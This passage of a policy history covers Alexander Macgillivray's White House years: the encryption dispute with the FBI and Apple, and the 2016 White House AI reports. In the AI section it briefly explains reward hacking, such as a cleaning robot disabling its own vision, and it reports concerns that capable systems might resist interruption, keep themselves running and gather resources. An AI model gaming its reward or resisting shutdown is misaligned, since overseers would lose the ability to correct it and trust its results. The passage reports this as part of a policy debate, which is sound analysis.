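Before it did, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, and on 2 December a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Some members of Congress called for a law on police access to encrypted data, although it was unclear whether either group of attackers had used encrypted messages to plan the attacks. The following week Felten and Daniel, but not Macgillivray, signed an interim reply on the White House page *Publicly affirm your support for strong encryption* (2015). They quoted Obama's support for "really strong encryption", asked for more comments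 and promised a meeting.

EFF's *Real Encryption Means Encryption Without Compromises* (2015) complained that the reply offered no conclusions. EFF also suspected that the two sides meant different things by "strong" encryption. EFF meant encryption that gives third parties no access of any kind, whereas Comey seemed to think that encryption could be strong and still include a key for the police.

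### The meeting of 10 December 2015

Macgillivray's only documented part in the dispute while in office was attending a meeting. Several attendees told The Washington Post, whose report NDTV republished, that he, Felten and Daniel had taken part. The White House would not comment on who attended or what they discussed. The American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy & Technology were among the groups present, according to FCW's *Privacy groups discuss encryption with White House*.

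The visitors described the meeting as positive but short on substance. Kevin Bankston, who directed New America's Open Technology Institute, said that the officials mostly listened and made clear they would like to move beyond the debate. He said they also cited a need for better technical education so that policymakers could understand the issue. He did not attribute that remark to any particular official, but it fits the CTO team's general belief in putting technologists into policy-making. Amie Stepanovich of Access Now said the officials repeated that they were not seeking legislation "right now" and expected to answer the petition by the end of the year.

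The same newspaper report quoted an administration official who asked not to be named. He was unsure what a law could require companies to do and doubted that the recent attacks had changed the factors behind the October decision. The report did not describe his job or indicate that he was at the meeting, and there is no good reason to attribute his words to Macgillivray.

EFF could not attend, so it spoke to White House staff by telephone that Friday and came away less encouraged. The staff knew the argument that safe backdoors were technically impossible but, in EFF's account, "didn't necessarily share" the concern.

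### Apple and the FBI

One of the San Bernardino attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, left a locked iPhone that belonged to his employer, the county. In February 2016 the Justice Department persuaded a federal judge to order Apple to help open it. Apple had no key to the phone, which could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the order required the company to write a version of its operating system without that protection. The FBI could then try every combination.

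The government stressed that it was asking for help with one phone, with the consent of its owner. Apple replied that the software would endanger all its customers. Apple could have tied the software to Farook's phone, but prosecutors elsewhere would have asked for the same help, and Apple would have had to keep a team and a tool ready for them. The method could also have damaged trust in software updates. People who suspected that the police had written an update might have refused to install it, and so missed fixes for security flaws.

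The White House backed the FBI in court, but it had not made the decision to sue, because the Justice Department pursues such cases independently. In early March the White House issued a statement calling its encryption policy "clear". It said the government firmly supported strong encryption, which protects trade, private information and free expression, but that encryption also posed a "grave challenge" to national security and law enforcement.

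This line is defensible, because encryption does have both effects and a government that doesn't know how to build safe access should not order companies to build it. But the statement didn't help companies decide what to do when the FBI contacted them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had made much the same complaint in January. At a meeting in San Jose, he urged senior officials to say "no backdoors", and Attorney General Loretta Lynch answered by talking about balance. Even Felten, who knew the technical objections well, said in public only that there were "protection equities on both sides".

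The courts never settled the question, because in late March the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an outside vendor was already most of the way to a solution when the government went to court, and that poor communication within the FBI had kept the right people from finding out. This undermines the FBI's claim that only Apple could help. It also points to a third option, in which police exploit existing flaws, although that gives them a reason to leave those flaws unrepaired.

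Fortune's *White House Not Backing Encryption Legislation, Say Sources* (2016) reported that in April the White House declined to publicly support a bill that would have given judges clearer authority to order help with encrypted data. Congress did not pass the bill. On 27 October 2016, a year after the petition reached its threshold, Human Rights Watch (2016) and other groups wrote to Obama that they had received "no substantive response" to the petition. They added that China had cited American rhetoric when it passed its own encryption law.

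### Can anyone build access safely?

Companies can build encryption that a third party can open. Many employers, for example, use disk encryption that lets their technical staff recover an employee's files. It is harder to do this for hundreds of millions of phones and thousands of police forces without making everyone's data easier to steal.

Phone networks offer some evidence, since the law already requires them to support wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception features in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American carriers and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. US agencies then urged people to use end-to-end encryption, which The Register (2025) called a reversal. Neither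 system was a form of key escrow, so these cases don't prove that escrow would fail, but they do show intruders finding front doors of the kind Comey described.

The most careful search for a compromise came after Macgillivray had left office. The working group behind the 2019 paper had members from both sides of the dispute, including Felten, Obama's former chief of staff Denis McDonough, and Jim Baker, the FBI's general counsel during the Apple case. For messages in transit, the group found no promising approach and advised against any change in policy. It thought locked phones were worth discussing further, if the spare key stayed inside the phone and nobody could extract it without physically having the phone. This design would at least prevent a mass theft of keys over the internet.

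Such a design would still need a second safeguard to stop a thief or border guard who had the phone from extracting the key. The group suggested further keys, which police would obtain through a separate process. Somebody would have to guard those keys too, and use them often, so part of the original problem would remain. The group endorsed no existing proposal. Baker himself later came out in favour of strong encryption, as Schneier noted in *Former FBI General Counsel Jim Baker Chooses Encryption Over Backdoors*.

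Macgillivray gave his own opinion on Twitter when the paper appeared, and Duo's *Working Group Attempts Consensus on Encryption, Lawful Access* quoted it. He said the members had pushed hard for consensus but had not agreed on any form of exceptional access they thought worthwhile. He was "skeptical that we will ever find a worthwhile approach", but said others might believe one was near. He wrote this more than two years after leaving the White House, and his view while in government is not on record. EFF's summary of its March 2017 conversation with him and Wong mentions net neutrality, searches of devices at the border and predictive policing, but not encryption.

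### Would criminals just switch?

Tony Scott, the US chief information officer, told FCW that the "really bad people" would choose products without a backdoor. Bankston's institute listed 16 popular apps for encrypted email, chat or calls that American regulation could not reach, because their makers were abroad or their code was open source. If a court shut down an open-source app, anyone with a copy of the code could set up another version.

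Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, counted 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 304 came from the United States and 546 from other countries, and 104 of the foreign products encrypted messages. The rest had no clear home country. The researchers collected suggestions from readers of Schneier's blog, then searched app stores and existing lists, and they described the total as a lower bound. They concluded that users could easily switch products and that a mandate to keep data readable to police would mostly affect innocent people.

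The survey provides convincing evidence of supply but little evidence of demand, because it counted products rather than users. The New York Times noted that users had not flocked to the foreign products, which novices can find hard to use. Apple's encryption worried the FBI because it was automatic. Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they learned of an access scheme.

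Schneier and colleagues accept that a mandate would catch some careless criminals, but they expect police to catch them anyway through other mistakes. The Los Angeles case makes that less certain. The parents would not have shopped for foreign encryption software, and without their messages there might have been no case. A mandate's effect also depends on whether it covers apps or phones. Installing a foreign messaging app takes a minute, but it may not help much if police can unlock the phone and read the messages.

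So a mandate would probably preserve evidence in some ordinary crimes, but do least against the organised groups and terrorists that politicians were worried about after the Paris attacks. Everyone else would face a greater risk of having their data stolen or demanded by foreign governments. On the evidence available in 2016, a mandate was not worth these risks for messages, and nobody had shown that it was for phones.

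In 2026 the United States still has no law requiring exceptional access, and the FBI had not changed its stance as of Tech Policy Press' *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position*. In the UK, a tribunal confirmed in November 2026 that the government had secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to read iCloud accounts. Apple had withdrawn its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the order was lawful and, according to Martin, will hear the case in the first half of 2027.

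## The White House's 2016 work on artificial intelligence

The White House opened the discussion on artificial intelligence itself, unlike the encryption debate, in which it spent two years responding to the FBI. In May 2016 it set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. Twenty departments and agencies joined, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration. The co-chairs were Ed Felten, Macgillivray's fellow deputy CTO, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, an adviser on the CTO's team, was executive secretary.

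The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and its partners, mostly universities, held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, and more than 2,000 people attended. The Seattle workshop dealt with law and governance, the Pittsburgh one with safety and control, and the others with social good, emerging uses and the economy. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, invited comments of up to 2,000 words on eleven topics, with a deadline less than four weeks away. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses in September. The request on data portability, published the same month, drew 22 responses.

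The subcommittee's policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), followed on 12 October with 23 recommendations. Its companion, the council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federal AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in the field in 2015. The case for public money was that companies do too little basic research because they bear its full cost but share the benefits with everyone. The plan's seven strategies included long-term research, safety and security, and shared data for training and testing AI. A third report, on jobs, came out in December.

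### Existing regulators first

The subcommittee did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. It said that if a risk fell under existing rules, such as those for cars or aircraft, officials should first ask whether the rules dealt with it and then whether to adapt them. Officials should also count both the risks that AI removed and those it added. According to the National Science and Technology Council, most commenters agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time.

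Self-driving cars were the main example. American drivers had about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car could match them only by handling many rare situations, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid a crash. A machine-learning system works best in situations like those in its training data, so developers need records of rare events. Aviation had ways to share incident reports across the industry, but carmakers had nothing comparable. The subcommittee therefore asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing data. This is a good argument for specialised regulators, since a general AI law would not have supplied the missing records.

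Commenters disagreed about who should adapt the rules. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank wary of regulation, told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that much of the work would probably fall to the courts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, argued that "individual cases make bad law" and wanted legislatures to pass reasonable statutes, one area of use at a time.

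Both approaches suit narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, because a driving system, for example, clearly falls under the transport regulator. They are less useful for a system that can do many kinds of tasks.

The subcommittee also wanted agencies to bring in senior technical experts and give them "seats at the table" when setting rules, which applied the CTO team's central belief to regulation. It recommended that the government improve its own use of AI by releasing more data, sharing good practice between agencies and helping the agencies that lagged behind. The Department of Labor had $14 million for research and development, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health. Labor could therefore do little to explore tools such as the Navy's digital tutor, whose trainees often outperformed experts with seven to ten years' experience. The subcommittee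 wanted independent randomised trials to confirm that result.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for an international treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The subcommittee recommended only that the government finish writing a single policy consistent with international humanitarian law.

### Fairness, and whether to open the code

The May 2016 big data report had warned that algorithms could reproduce past discrimination. The subcommittee added an example, from the researcher Moritz Hardt, in which a system discriminates although its data are representative and nobody intended any harm. In the example, a company trains a system to spot false names. The system learns that a first name nobody else has is more likely to be false, which is true on average because people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. But members of a small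 ethnic group with its own naming traditions also have rare first names, so the system wrongly flags their names more often.

In 2014, EPIC had told the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) that organisations should make the algorithms used in big data public. Castro and New, of the Center for Data Innovation, opposed such disclosure in their comments to OSTP. They argued that companies would lose valuable intellectual property and that few consumers or policymakers could understand the code, which might also change as the system learned. They preferred "responsibility by design", under which companies would look for unfair outcomes themselves and regulators could audit a system if evidence of harm emerged.

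Hardt's example supports part of their argument. The system's code need not mention ethnicity, so reading it might reveal nothing, whereas running the system on names from different groups would quickly expose the problem. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, similarly said at the Pittsburgh workshop that because these systems were so opaque, the best protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and test for each one. But Castro and New's remedy has a gap. It often takes an audit to find the evidence that would justify an audit, so rights groups had good reason to want outsiders to have access before anyone could prove harm.

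The subcommittee took a middle position. It recommended that federal agencies test the effectiveness and fairness of AI they used for important decisions about people. It also recommended that agencies funding such systems through grants to states and cities review the grant terms to ensure that the systems produced results in a "sufficiently transparent fashion", but it did not define "sufficiently". Neither recommendation covered private banks or employers.

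EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* contained no complaint about this. It quoted the policy report's conclusion that AI systems must be "open, transparent, and understandable". This conclusion was close to what EPIC had campaigned for, but it was not among the 23 recommendations.

### General AI and "current policy"

The policy report defines general AI as a future system that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The National Science and Technology Council saw a "broad chasm" between general and narrow AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow AI had made little progress. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called AI as broad as human intelligence "very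 unlikely" within 20 years.

The council also described the fear that an AI might design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until people lost control of their future or died out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council thought it prudent to give harmful superintelligence "some attention", but not to make it the main driver of policy.

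The council's forecast that human-level AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 is hard to reconcile with a survey it cited, in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. In the council's favour, AI researchers had long been too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

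The argument that the policies would be the same is stronger, and the responses to the request offer a way to test it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI, published passages from some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI chose the passages, so they do not show how common each view was.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, proposed four research topics for long-term safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere that the subcommittee quoted at length, also covered two of them. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The other was how to supervise a system when people can check only some of its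 work. The council was right that, on these topics, work on ordinary products overlaps with work on general AI.

But the institute also wanted to know how to stop a system from resisting when people try to interrupt it. The makers of a cleaning robot have little reason to study this, because the owner can switch it off. The makers of current products would probably neglect such problems if no one else worked on safety. None of the 23 recommendations called specifically for research on controlling general AI, although one called for long-term AI research and another for a mature field of AI safety engineering.

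### Watch for it, or prepare for it?

In its own response, MIRI said the danger was that machines might pursue their goals too well when those goals were not quite what people meant, not that they would become conscious and rebel. MIRI quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a system told to maximise one thing will often push to an extreme whatever its instructions leave out. A sufficiently capable system would also try to keep running and gather resources, because both would help it finish its task.

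MIRI wanted technical research to begin at once because nobody knew when breakthroughs would come and useful theory can take a long time to develop. Probability theory, for example, existed long before the machine-learning systems it now helps to analyse. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI likewise wrote that public funding could help researchers address the problem before they had to react to serious failures.

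Others thought even discussing the subject did harm. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, an assumption MIRI had rejected. AAAI made the more serious objection that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that successes on narrow problems had misled the public. But it also called safety research on existing systems urgent, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

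AAAI's scepticism does not refute MIRI's argument, which depends on whether the research would take longer than the time left after a warning, not on whether general AI is close. The subcommittee planned to watch for milestones, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework, and to report on them to senior officials. Obama similarly told *Wired* that if people kept an eye on benchmarks, a later generation would see general AI coming and "figure it out". This works only if the milestones come early enough and outsiders can see them. The council itself warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor.

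MIRI and the subcommittee were much closer on regulation. MIRI recommended against broad rules because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. But it wanted government to encourage developers to cooperate, since a race would tempt them to cut corners on safety. The subcommittee made no recommendation on that, but MIRI still called the report's policy recommendations on general AI reasonable.

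Hibbard (2016) judged the report more harshly in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The OSTP report noted that many people had compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that officials had chosen the milder comparison to avoid alarming the public.

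By 2026 the "broad chasm" has narrowed a great deal, since a single model can translate, write software and work on research mathematics. The 20-year forecast now looks much less safe than in 2016. The warning about secrecy has come true, because the leading laboratories disclose less about their models than they did then.

### Jobs, and a line about the future

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. Such a wide range gives little indication of how much help workers would need. For comparison, the report noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. That is reassuring only if people who lose their jobs can find similar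 ones, which could be difficult because automation might shrink a whole occupation at once. The report acknowledged that much depended on how fast and how concentrated the losses were.

They expected low-paid and less-educated workers to suffer most. They wrote that "aggressive policy action" would be needed, and proposed better education and training, stronger unemployment insurance and more bargaining power for workers. Holdren and Smith signed the covering letters of both this report and the October one. Human-level AI within 20 years was "very unlikely" in the October letter and "unlikely" in the new one. The change went unexplained and may have been only editorial.

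When Axios asked about AI and automation, Macgillivray quoted Obama's line that Americans "have never been afraid of the future" and said it largely defined how the team thought about the subject. That attitude is compatible with almost any policy. Macgillivray's published answer did not mention lost jobs, unfair systems or loss of control, or say what government should do about them. Smith, answering the same question, did talk about teaching people new skills and using AI on problems in housing and labour. Axios condensed the interview, so Macgillivray may have said more about risk than it printed. Still, the line fits poorly with the December report, whose signatories thought some Americans had good reason to worry.

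### Who kickstarted the AI strategy?

Macgillivray listed "kickstarting the AI strategy" among his accomplishments, but the main documents of 2016 give prominence to other people:

| Document | People responsible |
|---|---|
| Request for information (June) | Ted Wackler signed it, and Lyons was the contact |
| Release of the responses (September) | Felten and Lyons |
| Policy report (October) | Holdren and Smith signed the letter; Felten and Garris co-chaired the subcommittee, with Lyons as executive secretary |
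| Research plan (October) | Bryan Biegel and James Kurose signed the letter; Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny led the task force that wrote it |
| Jobs report (December) | Jason Furman, Holdren, Cecilia Muñoz, Smith and Jeffrey Zients signed the letter |

The policy report does not name Macgillivray. He may still have contributed to it, because the council thanked OSTP's staff collectively. But Lyons was the named contact for AI, as Macgillivray was for data portability, and Smith credited the public events to Lyons and Felten.

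It isn't clear what Macgillivray meant by "the AI strategy". If he meant the research plan, the claim is hard to support, because Felten's subcommittee commissioned the plan and research officials from several agencies wrote it. He more likely meant the whole initiative. Holdren and Smith said that the Tech Policy Task Force, which Macgillivray had helped to create, had helped to start it. He may therefore have helped get the White House interested in AI and then left the work to Felten and Lyons. That would fit the word "kickstarting", but it is an inference from his own claim and the task force's role, and it gives no grounds for crediting or blaming him for the report's position on general AI.

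Macgillivray's part is much clearer after he returned to the White House in December 2021, when the tech team's responsibilities explicitly included AI. MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down* reported that he led much of OSTP's AI work until June 2023, and Bloomberg Law reported that he helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
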